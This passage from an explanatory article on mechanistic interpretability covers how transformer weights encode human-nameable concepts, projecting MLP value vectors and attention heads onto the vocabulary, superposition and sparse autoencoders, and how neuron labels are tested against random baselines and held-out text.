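# Human-nameable concepts in language model weights, and editing behaviour through them

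## How a transformer's weights read and write information

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Its computation depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed afterwards. A small model has more than a hundred million weights, and some large ones have a trillion. The weights are arranged in matrices, and each row or column of a matrix is a vector. The model is trained only to predict text, yet some of these vectors correspond to subjects that a person can name. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks, investigate how often this happens and whether changing such a vector changes the model's behaviour in the way the vector's name suggests.

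*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022) examined vectors from the weight matrices of GPT-2, a model that OpenAI released in 2019. For each vector, it ranked the model's whole vocabulary by how strongly the vector promotes each word. Although no one had labelled the vectors, the top words for one were drinks, coffee, tea, soda, burgers, bar and sushi. For another, they were kg, percent, spread, total, yards, pounds and hours.

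### From text to a vector and back

The model splits its input into tokens, which are common words, pieces of rarer words, and punctuation marks. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens. An embedding matrix stores one vector for each of them, 768 numbers long in the smallest GPT-2, and the model replaces each input token with its vector. In the smallest GPT-2, the vectors then pass through twelve transformer blocks, one after another. Each block has an attention layer, which moves information from earlier positions in the text to later ones, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron, or feed-forward) layer, which processes each position separately.

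Neither kind of layer replaces the vector it receives. It computes something from that vector and adds the result to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. At any depth it equals the original embedding plus everything that the layers so far have added. The stream does no processing of its own; layers affect one another only through what they add to it and what they read from it. This is why one can ask what a single component contributed, right down to a single vector. (A normalisation step also rescales the stream before each layer reads it. Like most analyses, theirs leaves this out, since most of the step can fold into the neighbouring weights.)

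After the last block, the output embedding matrix turns the final vector $x$ into probabilities. It has one row $e_w$ for each token $w$. The dot product $e_w \cdot x$ gives that token a score, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p(w) = \frac{\exp(e_w \cdot x)}{\sum_u \exp(e_u \cdot x)}$$

A direction in the residual stream can therefore have a literal meaning at the output. For example, moving $x$ towards the row for "coffee" raises the score of "coffee".

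### The MLP layer as a sum of vectors

The MLP layers hold about two thirds of the weights in the blocks, as Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, point out. In the original design such a layer consists of two matrices with a nonlinear function $f$ between them. Taking the matrices apart row by row turns the layer into a sum (bias terms omitted):

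$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i m_i v_i, \qquad m_i = f(x \cdot k_i)$$

Each term of the sum is one neuron, and the smallest GPT-2 has 3,072 of them per layer. A neuron reads from the residual stream through its input weights, the vector $k_i$. The product $x \cdot k_i$ is large when the residual stream points in the direction of $k_i$. The neuron's activation $m_i$ is the output of the function $f$, which removes or nearly removes negative results. The neuron writes through its value vector $v_i$, which the layer adds to the residual stream in proportion to $m_i$. The drinks vector is one of the 36,864 value vectors in the smallest GPT-2.

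A neuron's output vector need not resemble the vector it uses to detect a pattern. In a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles, Geva, Schuster and colleagues found a neuron in the thirteenth layer that responded most to text that stopped partway through a range of times, such as opening hours still missing the closing time. A useful output would be a likely continuation, whose vector differs from the one that detects the pattern. They also found that a typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer, so the layer's output combines hundreds of value vectors, and usually no single one determines it.

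The effect of one value vector on one token follows from the softmax formula. Adding $m_i v_i$ to the stream multiplies the token's unnormalised probability by

$$\exp(m_i \, e_w \cdot v_i)$$

In the exponent, the score $e_w \cdot v_i$ is fixed after training, while the neuron's activation $m_i$ depends on the input. Suppose the score for "coffee" is 0.5. When the activation is 4, "coffee" becomes $e^2$, or about 7.4, times more likely relative to a token whose score is zero. When the activation is zero, the vector has no effect, even if its meaning looks clear. The scores for the entire vocabulary can be computed from the weights alone, without running the model on any text. This operation, called vocabulary projection, produced the list of drinks. It treats $v_i$ as though it went straight to the output, although the layers in between also read it and may write something in response.

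One reason to examine neurons individually, rather than in arbitrary combinations, is that the function $f$ acts on each neuron separately. This makes the neurons what *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls a privileged basis. The residual stream has no such basis, because rotating it, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. There is therefore no particular reason for a single coordinate of the stream to mean anything, whereas a single neuron might.

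Most current models use a gated version of the MLP layer. Noam Shazeer proposed the most popular variant, SwiGLU, in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020), and according to *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) it has become standard in open models such as Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2. The layer is still a sum of value vectors. Only the activation changes, because each neuron now has a second reading vector, the gate $g_i$:

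$$m_i = \mathrm{Swish}(x \cdot g_i)\,(x \cdot k_i)$$

Swish is close to zero for strongly negative inputs and close to the input for large positive ones. The gate therefore largely determines whether the neuron acts, and $x \cdot k_i$ determines how strongly and with which sign. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, point out that the same neuron can therefore add its value vector in one context and subtract it in another. They imagine a neuron whose gate detects that a verb should come next and whose other two vectors both correspond to the word "review". When a verb should come next, the neuron strengthens the stream's existing component along the "review" direction, whether that component is positive or negative.

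Reversing the signs of both $k_i$ and $v_i$ in a gated neuron does not change its behaviour, because the two reversals cancel. The bottom of the neuron's vocabulary ranking therefore matters as much as the top, and a reader cannot tell from the top tokens alone whether the neuron usually promotes or suppresses them. The list of top tokens is more reliable in GPT-2, where large activations are positive.

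Some large models also divide the MLP layer into many smaller ones, called experts, and send each token through only a few. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives DeepSeek-V3 as an example. In such models, the sum above describes each expert.

### Weights, activations and two kinds of intervention

In these formulas, $k_i$, $g_i$, $v_i$ and the rows $e_w$ are weights, which are the same for every input. The stream $x$ and the coefficients $m_i$ are activations, which the model computes afresh for each input.

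A model's behaviour can therefore be changed through its weights or its activations. A weight edit changes the stored model, for instance by replacing some $v_i$ with another vector, and affects how the model processes every later input. Steering changes activations while the model runs, usually by adding a chosen vector to the residual stream, and leaves the stored weights unchanged. Barez and colleagues also distinguish permanent edits from steering at run time.

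Editing weights can have the same effect as editing activations. For example, setting $v_i$ to zero in the weights gives exactly the same outputs as forcing $m_i$ to zero at every token. Both count as ablation, the removal of a component to see what changes. A weight edit is saved in the model file and needs no extra code, but nobody can switch it off for a single conversation, and further training may undo it. A rewritten value vector also makes no difference on inputs where its neuron is inactive.

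### Concepts without labels

At each position in the training text, the usual objective penalises the model by $-\log p(w)$, where $w$ is the token that actually came next. This formula has no term for a category such as drinks. Researchers who say that a concept emerged spontaneously need only mean that training used no labels for it. The regularities of human writing are still a cause of the concept, and how they push some vectors towards a single subject is a separate question.

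In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017), Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever trained a recurrent network, an earlier type of language model than the transformer, to predict the next byte of 82 million Amazon product reviews. One of its 4,096 units turned out to track whether a review was favourable. A threshold on that unit classified film reviews as positive or negative with 92.30% accuracy, compared with 92.88% for a classifier using all 4,096 units. Fixing the unit's activation at a positive or negative value, without changing the weights, made the network write reviews of the corresponding kind, although the negative ones sometimes contained positive sentences.

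*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) measured how unevenly weight vectors score the tokens in the vocabulary. It used kurtosis, a statistic that is high when a few tokens score far above or below the rest. In the open model OLMo 2, kurtosis rose sharply early in training, mostly in the middle and final layers, which is evidence that the model learns this uneven pattern. The tokens that stand out may still be unrelated words, and a person or another language model has to read them and name any concept they share.

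That step involves judgement. A concept here is a group of words, examples or properties that people recognise as belonging together and can name. "Drinks" fits the first four tokens of the GPT-2 vector well, but burgers, bar and sushi follow, so "things to order when eating out" would cover the list better. Barez and colleagues define concepts more broadly, as any reusable unit of information, and allow that a network may rely on some that people have no words for, which a search for nameable vectors would miss.

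### Three claims about a vector

Calling something "the drinks vector" can mean at least three things.

- The vector looks nameable: its top tokens, or the texts that activate its neuron, share a subject.
- The vector causes the behaviour in its name: the model mentions drinks more readily when the neuron is active, and less readily without it.
- Editing the vector changes that behaviour and nothing else.

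Researchers measure an edit's success by its efficacy, which is how fully it achieves the intended change, and its specificity, which is how far it leaves everything else unchanged.

Each of these claims needs its own evidence. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reviews 138 studies and sets separate standards of evidence for descriptions, mechanisms and control. A label based on hand-picked examples is weak support even for a description; it should also predict what happens on examples nobody has looked at yet. A claim about a mechanism needs an intervention that has the predicted effect, and a claim about control needs checks for side effects and for whether the change lasts.

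An intervention that changes a model's answer does not always show how the model ordinarily reaches that answer. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a case from Makelov and colleagues (2024) in which an intervention changed the answer by activating a normally inactive pathway through the network. Conversely, removing a neuron that the model does use may change nothing if other neurons do the same job. Barez and colleagues stress that even correctly identifying a mechanism does not guarantee control, because the same behaviour may have other sources and an edit that works in one setting may fail in another.

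### Neurons that mix concepts

Many neurons have no obvious single name. A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to, or promotes, several unrelated concepts, and monosemantic if it responds to or promotes only one. Elhage and colleagues wrote in 2022 that monosemantic neurons seem to be rare in large language models. It is still unclear how much of this polysemanticity is real. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) cites a proposal by Cammarata that much of it is only apparent, and arises because neurons generalise across patterns whose relation people overlook. Single neurons can still be a useful unit of study even when many are polysemantic. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that about a hundred MLP neurons were enough to control whether a model made its verbs agree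 with their subjects.

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly. A feature here is any property of the input that the network represents, whether or not people can name it. A 768-dimensional space has room for only 768 directions at right angles to one another, but for vastly more that are nearly at right angles. Two directions picked at random typically have a cosine similarity of around 0.04 in magnitude, where 0 means a right angle and 1 means the same direction. This overlap causes interference, since each active feature also looks like a faint trace of many others. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in small artificial networks. Barez and colleagues caution that it is still a hypothesis in large language models, because polysemantic neurons can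 also arise when features do not outnumber neurons.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for pulling such mixtures apart. It is a second, separate network that learns to rewrite an activation vector $h$ of the language model as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. With the directions as the columns of a matrix $D$, and $z$ as the list of how much of each to use, training minimises, on average over many activations,

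$$\|h - Dz\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j |z_j|$$

The squared term penalizes inaccurate copies. The other term penalizes every direction in use, so that most entries of $z$ end up at zero, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. Many of the resulting directions are easier to name than neurons. But the objective rewards only accuracy and sparsity, so people again have to find nameable directions afterwards and test them. An SAE is also trained on activations, so applying it to a weight vector means comparing that vector with the dictionary's directions or passing it through the SAE as if it were an activation.

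## What single weight vectors say when projected onto the vocabulary

The list of drinks shows which words one GPT-2 neuron promotes, but not which texts activate it or whether those texts are related to the words. In 2020, Geva, Schuster and colleagues studied both the texts that activate neurons and the words those neurons promote, using a 16-layer Wikipedia model that later work calls WikiLM.

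### Input patterns and next words

"Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories" sampled ten MLP neurons from each layer of WikiLM, 160 of the model's 65,536. It computed each neuron's activation on every prefix of every sentence in the training text. ("I love dogs" has three prefixes: "I", "I love" and "I love dogs".) For each neuron, a graduate student in language processing then read the 25 prefixes with the highest activations, described any patterns that occurred in at least three of them, and marked each pattern as shallow, such as a repeated last word, or semantic, such as a shared topic.

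The students found at least one pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. Between 65% and 80% of the prefixes fitted at least one pattern. A neuron in the first layer responded to text ending in "substitutes", one in the sixth to military text ending in "base" or "bases", and one in the last layer to text about television shows. Shallow patterns dominated layers 1 to 9, and semantic ones were more common from layer 10 upwards. In a test without human judges, deleting the last word of a prefix changed the activation less in the upper layers, which is consistent with this shift.

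These figures have no proper baseline. The threshold of three rests on the argument that three random sentences would rarely share a pattern. But the 25 prefixes that best match even an arbitrary direction would resemble one another to some extent, and the study did not measure how much.

"Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories" compared the top-ranked word in each value vector's vocabulary projection with the word that followed the prefix that most strongly activated the neuron. The two almost never agreed in layers 1 to 10. Above that, agreement rose to 3.5%, against 0.0004% for a word picked at random from the vocabulary of about 268,000. That baseline is easy to beat, because a few common words make up much of any text.

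Of the 100 value vectors that put the most probability on a single word, 97 were in layers 11 to 16. For 46 of the 100, the predicted word followed at least one of the neuron's 50 strongest prefixes. One neuron in layer 15 had "part" as its top word, which followed 92% of its strongest prefixes, as in "owing in large part". Another had "jail", which followed 4%. Some upper-layer neurons therefore act almost like lookup rules for the next word. But in every layer, the top word of the combined output matched no individual neuron's top word in at least 68% of cases.

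### From a fixed score to a probability

In 2022, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues looked beyond the top word to what the whole upper end of the ranking had in common. Their reason for trusting the ranking comes from the softmax formula. When the layer adds $m_i v_i$ to the stream $x$, the probability of token $w$ becomes

$$p(w \mid x + m_i v_i) = \frac{\exp(e_w \cdot x + m_i\, e_w \cdot v_i)}{\sum_u \exp(e_u \cdot x + m_i\, e_u \cdot v_i)} \;\propto\; \exp(e_w \cdot x)\,\exp(m_i\, e_w \cdot v_i)$$

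Each token gets a separate factor because the exponential of a sum is a product. A positive $m_i$ scales all the scores $e_w \cdot v_i$ without changing their order, so a single ranking can describe the vector on all inputs where $m_i$ is positive. A negative $m_i$ reverses the order.

Only differences between scores matter, because the denominator is common to all tokens. For any two tokens $a$ and $b$, with $p$ and $p'$ as the probabilities before and after the update,

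$$\log\frac{p'(a)}{p'(b)} = \log\frac{p(a)}{p(b)} + m_i\,(e_a - e_b)\cdot v_i$$

A vector that gave every token the same score would change nothing, however large that score was.

Take a vocabulary of three tokens, and call $e_w \cdot x$ the token's logit. The neuron has an activation of 2.

| Token | Logit before | Score from $v_i$ | Logit after | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
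| cow | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| dog | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.24 | 0.73 |
| tea | 0 | −1 | −2 | 0.09 | 0.005 |

The probability of "dog" rises from about 0.24 to 0.73, overtaking "cow". The vector leaves the logit of "cow" at 2, but "cow" still loses more than half its probability because the probabilities must sum to one. A token can therefore lose first place without any vector lowering its logit.

### How many top tokens share a concept

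To find out how often the rankings make sense to people, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues drew ten value vectors at random from each layer, for a total of 120 from the smallest GPT-2 and 160 from WikiLM. Graduate students saw the 30 highest-scoring tokens for each vector and looked for patterns that covered at least four of the tokens. They marked each pattern as semantic (mammals, for example) or syntactic (past-tense verbs, for example). For WikiLM, whose vocabulary contains many names, they could also mark a pattern as names. They spent an average of 8.5 minutes on each vector.

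In the one example the paper prints in full, the students assigned 24 of a WikiLM vector's 30 tokens to "positions/directions". Tokens such as "front", "rear", "aft", "upstream" and "northbound" fit that description easily, but "Past" and "Then" fit it only loosely. The students also recorded a "naming" pattern for "Name", "surname" and "name", although a pattern required at least four tokens.

Overall, 37% of the top tokens in GPT-2 and 55% in WikiLM fitted some pattern. In an average GPT-2 list, that is about 11 of the 30 tokens. Because these are percentages of tokens, they do not show how many vectors a person could name. The GPT-2 result is compatible with a third of the vectors having perfectly uniform lists, or with every vector having a third of its list on one subject.

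The students also examined ten random vectors with the same mean and spread as the real ones. They assigned 16% of the top tokens to a pattern in GPT-2 and 23% in WikiLM, probably because related words have similar embeddings, so a direction that happens to score one word highly tends to score its neighbours highly too. In WikiLM, all the patterns in the random lists were names. The difference between real and random vectors is much clearer for semantic patterns in GPT-2, which covered 24.9% of the top tokens for real vectors and 4% for random ones. The control group was small, but sampling error seems unlikely to explain a gap of that size.

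Geva, Caciularu and colleagues think the true share of meaningful tokens is higher than they measured, because the students had no context, many tokens were rare words or fragments, and some patterns require unusual knowledge, such as villages in Europe near rivers. They may well be right, but better-informed students would presumably find more patterns in the random lists too, so the raw percentages could rise without the gap growing.

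Projecting the combined output of a whole layer revealed far fewer concepts than projecting single vectors. Leaving aside patterns of punctuation and common words such as "the", only 12% of the top tokens in GPT-2 and 20% in WikiLM fitted a concept. People could therefore recognise most of the concepts only when the terms of the sum were projected separately. The method might still miss concepts that arise only when several value vectors act together.

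### Promotion and elimination

In their 2020 study, Geva, Schuster and colleagues found that when the model's top prediction changed at an MLP layer, the new prediction was rarely that layer's own top word. They conjectured that the layer might work by suppressing the current top prediction, which would allow another candidate to replace it.

The 2022 study tested this by applying the output embedding matrix to the residual stream at every layer, as though the model stopped there. It used 2,000 examples in WikiLM and in a larger, 24-layer GPT-2. In each layer, it took the ten neurons with the largest contributions ($|m_i|\,\lVert v_i \rVert$) and computed each one's effective score for a particular token, $m_i\, e_w \cdot v_i$. It examined cases where the model's eventual answer moved into first place and stayed there, and cases where the leading candidate fell behind other tokens.

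In GPT-2, these ten neurons gave rising tokens an average score of 1.3, with a typical maximum of 8.5 and minimum of −4.9. This is not very surprising, since the study selected these tokens because they rose. The falling tokens, which are more informative, had an average score of 0.1, with a maximum of 4.0 and a minimum of −3.6, so the strongest neurons promoted them about as much as they suppressed them. Like "cow" in the example, they lost first place mainly because another token gained. This is evidence against the veto conjecture, at least as the usual mechanism.

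The evidence is weaker in WikiLM, where the average was close to zero for both rising and falling tokens and only the extremes differed. The ten largest contributions, which come from 0.24% of the neurons, also typically make up only about 5% of the total size of all contributions in a layer. That share is large for so few neurons, but thousands of small negative scores could add up to an effect that the analysis did not include.

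The pattern does not hold in the last two layers of GPT-2 and the last three of WikiLM, where some of the strongest neurons sharply lower the leading candidate's score. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues traced the extreme scores, positive and negative, to a small set of value vectors, 1.7% of the total in GPT-2 and 1.1% in WikiLM. Some are in the upper layers and promote rare, unlikely tokens, while others occur throughout the network and promote very common ones. Both kinds are active mainly when the input is three tokens or shorter, or when the next token is obvious, such as the full stop at the end of a sentence. The researchers suggest that the vectors for rare tokens pass a finished prediction along without changing the order of its leading candidates.

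Newer models may have a similar division between earlier and later layers. Gerstner and Schütze compared the input and output weights of neurons in 12 models with gated MLP layers. In the early-middle layers, most of the neurons they could classify add to the direction they detect, whereas neurons in later layers tend more towards reducing it. They link the early strengthening to factual recall, which first requires the model to build a fuller representation of the subject. This does not directly repeat the 2022 test, because their measure concerns the direction a neuron detects, not the model's current top token.

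### Where the projection misleads

Vocabulary projection ignores the layers that follow, so it is more reliable for a vector in the last layer than for one in an early layer. Early layers may also encode information in a different form from the one the output matrix decodes. Geva, Schuster and colleagues call it naive to assume that all layers share the same space, and think a mismatch might explain why the early value vectors in their study did not predict the next word.

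Yet students in the 2022 study found themed lists in early layers too. The two results are compatible, because a vector that promotes words about hospitals may serve to mark the text as medical for later layers, even if none of those words is a sensible continuation.

Running the model shows a vector's effect more completely than projecting the vector onto the vocabulary. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) fixed a neuron's activation at a high value on 32 short random texts and recorded which tokens' logits changed most on average. These changes include the effects of later layers responding to the neuron. They describe the projection as correlational because it involves no intervention on the model. But the projection takes only one matrix multiplication, which matters when there are hundreds of thousands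 of neurons to describe.

Tokenisation makes the lists harder to read because some entries are only parts of words. To make GPT-2's output less toxic, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues picked ten value vectors with reassuring words at the top of their lists. One of these lists is respectful, honorable, healthy, decent, fair, "erning", neutral, peacefully, respected, "reconc". The last fragment presumably belongs to "reconcile", but "erning" could come from "governing", "concerning" or "discerning". A reader with a theme in mind will tend to complete the fragments to match it.

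A token can also rank highly because its embedding is long, since the score $e_w \cdot v_i$ depends on the length of $e_w$ as well as its direction. Avrahamy and colleagues had to exclude glitch tokens from their search for meaningful directions in weight vectors because the search kept converging on them. These tokens were so rare in training that their embeddings were never learned properly, and some have extreme lengths. A list full of strange tokens may therefore reflect the embedding matrix more than the neuron.

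The projection usually also skips the final normalisation. Rescaling a vector to a standard length cannot change how it ranks tokens, but GPT-2's normalisation also multiplies each coordinate by its own learned weight, which can. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues computed the top 30 tokens with and without normalisation for every value vector in GPT-2. On average, the two lists shared roughly 23 of their 30 tokens, or 64.5% of all the tokens that appeared in either list. Skipping normalisation would usually preserve a list's theme, but not its exact tokens or their order. Gur-Arieh and colleagues include the normalisation in their projection.

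Finally, some neurons have functions that no list of words could describe. Avrahamy and colleagues mention neurons that regulate the model's confidence and others that track position in the text. A neuron may therefore have a specific function even if its word list is meaningless.

### Attention heads as tables of word pairs

Researchers have extended the projection to attention layers, which consist of several heads. For each position in the text, a head gives every available position a weight, takes the weighted average of their residual-stream vectors, multiplies it by a matrix $W_{VO}$, and adds the result to the stream. Another matrix, $W_{QK}$, determines the weights. Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, turned both matrices into tables with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. For $W_{VO}$, the entry for a source token $s$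 and a target token $t$ is

$$M_{st} = e_s^\top W_{VO}\, e_t$$

If the head attended only to a position that held the plain embedding of $s$, this number would be the head's direct contribution to the logit of $t$. For GPT-2, the table has about 2.5 billion entries. One can also split $W_{VO}$ into a sum of rank-one pieces, each of which reads one direction and writes another, much like a neuron without the nonlinearity.

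Dar and colleagues read the 50 highest-scoring pairs for some of the 384 heads in GPT-2 medium. They found heads for geography, gender, spelling and parts of words, among others. They picked these heads by hand, so the examples show that such heads exist but not how common they are.

They also projected the input weights of MLP neurons. The product $k_i \cdot e_w$ shows how strongly a neuron would respond to the bare embedding of $w$. In about 5% of GPT-2 medium's neurons, the input weights and the value vector shared at least 15 of their top 100 tokens. In these neurons, both lists often concerned the same topic, such as months, organs or the media. In the other 95%, the value vector's top tokens are a poor guide to those of the input weights.

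Comparing models offers more objective support. Dar and colleagues took two copies of BERT (an older model that fills in missing words) trained from different random starting weights, and matched the layers of one to the layers of the other by the similarity of their weights. Layers tended to match the layer with the same number after projection onto the vocabulary, but the matching looked random without the projection. The vocabulary seems to provide common coordinates for models whose internal coordinates are unrelated.

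They also fine-tuned the top three layers of the smallest GPT-2 to classify film reviews and projected the changes in its weights onto the vocabulary. Many of the changes corresponded to words like "amazing", "masterpiece" and "incompetence". These words appeared in the weights that read from the residual stream, but not in the value vectors or attention weights that write to it. This is awkward for the method, because the weights that write to the stream ought to be the easiest to interpret. The words may be missing there because the fine-tuned model no longer had to produce words, only to label reviews as positive or negative.

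Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, developed a systematic way to read these tables and tested it on six models, the largest being Llama-3.1 70B. They assembled word pairs for 20 relations, such as country to capital, verb to past tense and English to French. A head's score for a relation is the share of pairs $(s, t)$ for which $t$ is among the highest entries in the row for $s$. They usually checked the top 10 entries, or the top 25 for the Llama models, which have a larger vocabulary, and counted a head as implementing the relation if it scored at least 15%.

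The scores predicted what heads did when the model ran. Elhelo and Geva gave Llama-3.1 8B short texts such as "This is a document about England" and checked whether each head promoted the right answer. When each head could attend only to the source word, the correlation between these results and the scores from the weights was between 0.71 and 0.95 for most relations, but 0.67 for mapping a word to its last letter. That last correlation fell to 0.36 when the heads could attend to the rest of the text, which suggests that context can change what a head does.

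In Pythia 12B, removing the heads with the highest scores for naming capitals reduced accuracy on that task from 97% to zero, without reducing accuracy on unrelated tasks. Removing the same number of other heads at random left accuracy on naming capitals at 95%. The separation was less clear for comparatives (such as "bigger"), where removing the highest-scoring heads cut accuracy from 91% to 20% on that task and from 92% to 63% on the control tasks. The effects were often smaller in the Llama models. Since the experiments removed up to 150 heads, or 250 in the largest model, they do not suggest that a single head handles each relation.

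For heads without a predefined relation, Elhelo and Geva asked GPT-4o to look for a pattern in the table. They gave it the 30 tokens whose embeddings $W_{VO}$ lengthened by the largest factor, with the top five targets for each, rather than the table's highest entries, which favour tokens with long embeddings. In GPT-2 XL, the selected pairs overlapped with the highest entries by only 1% on average, so what a reader sees depends largely on how the entries are selected.

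GPT-4o reported a pattern for 62% of the heads in GPT-2 XL and Pythia 6.9B. The figure was between 60% and 96% in the middle and upper layers but 20% to 60% in the early and last ones. One head mapped units of time to larger ones: day to month, month to year, year to decade. In 80% of the cases they checked, human judges agreed with GPT-4o about whether a pattern was present. The method cannot detect operations that word pairs do not capture, such as idioms, and it does not examine $W_{QK}$, which determines which tokens the head attends to.

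### Value vectors in newer models

The annotation figures from 2020 and 2022 are now mainly of historical interest. They describe WikiLM, which has 247 million weights, and the smallest GPT-2, which has fewer. Later studies have used different measures, so none of them updates the 37% figure.

Avrahamy and colleagues measured a rise in kurtosis in OLMo 2, which is evidence that newer models develop the kind of uneven rankings that made the drinks list possible. They found a similar pattern across the layers of other model families. But rankings dominated by a clear subject are not typical. In Llama 2 7B, value vectors that earlier researchers had chosen for their clear subjects had a median kurtosis higher than that of 90% of random neurons in the same layers.

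The two ends of a neuron's vocabulary ranking can be very different, as in one gated neuron in layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B. Its activation is positive on technical text about negative and positive quantities, where it promotes words such as "negative" and "positive". On phrases like "it wasn't until 1817", its activation is negative, which reverses the ranking, so it promotes "wasn't", "until" and "waiting".

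Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested how well such lists can be used to describe a neuron or direction. They gave a language model the top and bottom 50 tokens and asked it for a description. They then had another model use the description to write five sentences that should activate the neuron and five that should not. In Llama-3.1 8B Instruct, the first set produced the higher average activation for 71% of neurons, while a useless description would score about 50%. Descriptions based on texts that activate the neuron scored 86%.

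The order reversed when they tested descriptions against outputs. They strengthened a direction, let the model write, and asked a judge to use the description to pick the resulting text from three candidates. For SAE directions in Gemma 2, the judge chose correctly 56.5% of the time with descriptions from vocabulary projection and 49.2% with descriptions from activating texts, where chance is 33%. The two sources can complement each other. For example, one direction was active on text about business and competition, while its vocabulary projection gave words about war. Together they suggest phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war".

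Avrahamy and colleagues got much worse results for the gate vectors of 20 neurons in Gemma 2 2B. They took the top 50 tokens, then the next 50, and so on, and had a language model describe each group. Only 10% of the descriptions predicted which sentences would activate the neuron more strongly, below the chance level of about 20%. Most of these groups came from below the top 50, so the result suggests that reading further down the raw list is a poor way to find a neuron's other concepts. It does not show that the first 50 tokens are useless. ROTATE, their method for splitting a weight vector into several directions before projecting it, produced descriptions that passed the same test 46% to 47% of the time in the same layers.

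## How to test whether a vector matches the concept it is named after

A name based on a word list or a few texts is a guess, and researchers test it by checking its predictions on new material. In a hypothetical example, 18 of the 20 Wikipedia passages that most activate a neuron in a model's middle layers are about rivers, so a researcher names the neuron "rivers". The researcher doesn't know that the neuron also responds to text about money moving through accounts, and that its value vector mainly promotes the word "flow". Only some of the usual tests would expose the mistake.

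### Comparison with random vectors

A shared subject among a neuron's top texts is weaker evidence for a name than it looks, because texts from another collection can suggest a different name just as strongly. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through BERT and ranked them by the value each produced in individual neurons in the final layer. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the question-and-answer site Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from a set of Wikipedia passages opened with dates, such as "On 15 September 1940", and those from novels described characters pulling out documents, business cards and walkie-talkies.

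Two annotators then looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether the sentences were top-ranked or chosen at random. Both found a pattern in the top-ranked sentences for 80% of 25 neurons and 82% of 33 random directions, but in only 14% of the sets of randomly chosen sentences. The top-ranked sentences therefore usually did have something in common, but this was as true for random directions as for neurons.

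Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to annotator error and partly to the geometry of BERT's vectors. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences farthest along almost any direction resemble each other. The four collections also occupy different regions of the space, so a direction's apparent meaning changes with the collection.

The "neurons" in this study are coordinates of BERT's output vector, not hidden units of an MLP layer. There was less reason to expect such coordinates to be meaningful, and MLP neurons may well do better against random directions, as GPT-2's value vectors did in the 2022 annotation study. The BERT study still shows why researchers need both a random baseline and a second source of text.

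To test the river neuron, annotators could read its top 20 passages mixed with those of random directions from the same layer. If they typically find a pattern covering 11 of a random direction's 20 passages, then a pattern covering 18 of the river neuron's is clearly better, and the neuron passes. Repeating the test on financial news would produce passages about cash flow, so the name "rivers" would hold only for Wikipedia.

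### Automated names and held-out text

Reading top texts by hand is too slow for hundreds of thousands of neurons. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, gave the work to GPT-4. For each of the 307,200 MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL, GPT-4 read five excerpts that strongly activated the neuron, along with the activation at each token, and wrote a short description. A simulator, also GPT-4, then saw only the description and predicted the activation at each token of ten other excerpts, five with high activations and five chosen at random. The description's score is the correlation between the predictions $s_t$ and the real activations $a_t$:

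$$r = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - \bar{s})(a_t - \bar{a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (s_t - \bar{s})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2}}$$

A perfect description would score 1 and a useless one about 0. The average score was 0.151. Over 1,000 neurons had descriptions that scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly, according to OpenAI's summary of the work.

Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, improved the method and applied it to all 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, at a cost of about five cents each. They described each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, because gated neurons can have large activations of either sign. Their main improvement was to write 25 candidate descriptions and keep the one that best predicted activations on held-out text. For one neuron in the last layer, a candidate about stability and reliability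 scored 0.08, while one that listed word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" scored 0.86. The neuron apparently responds to spelling, although some of its top words suggest a concept.

On 100 random neurons, the automated descriptions scored 0.61 on average, and a human expert's scored 0.55. The expert could use the simulator's scores to revise a description, but tried only about three versions per neuron. Choi and colleagues had fine-tuned their simulator on automated descriptions, so they repeated the comparison with a larger Llama model without that training. The automated descriptions still scored slightly higher, at 0.38 compared with 0.34, but both scores were much lower than before. Scores therefore appear to depend heavily on the simulator, which makes them hard to compare across studies. Choi and colleagues warn that a fine-tuned simulator may learn links between descriptions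 and activations that a human reader would not see.

### Names that are too broad or too narrow

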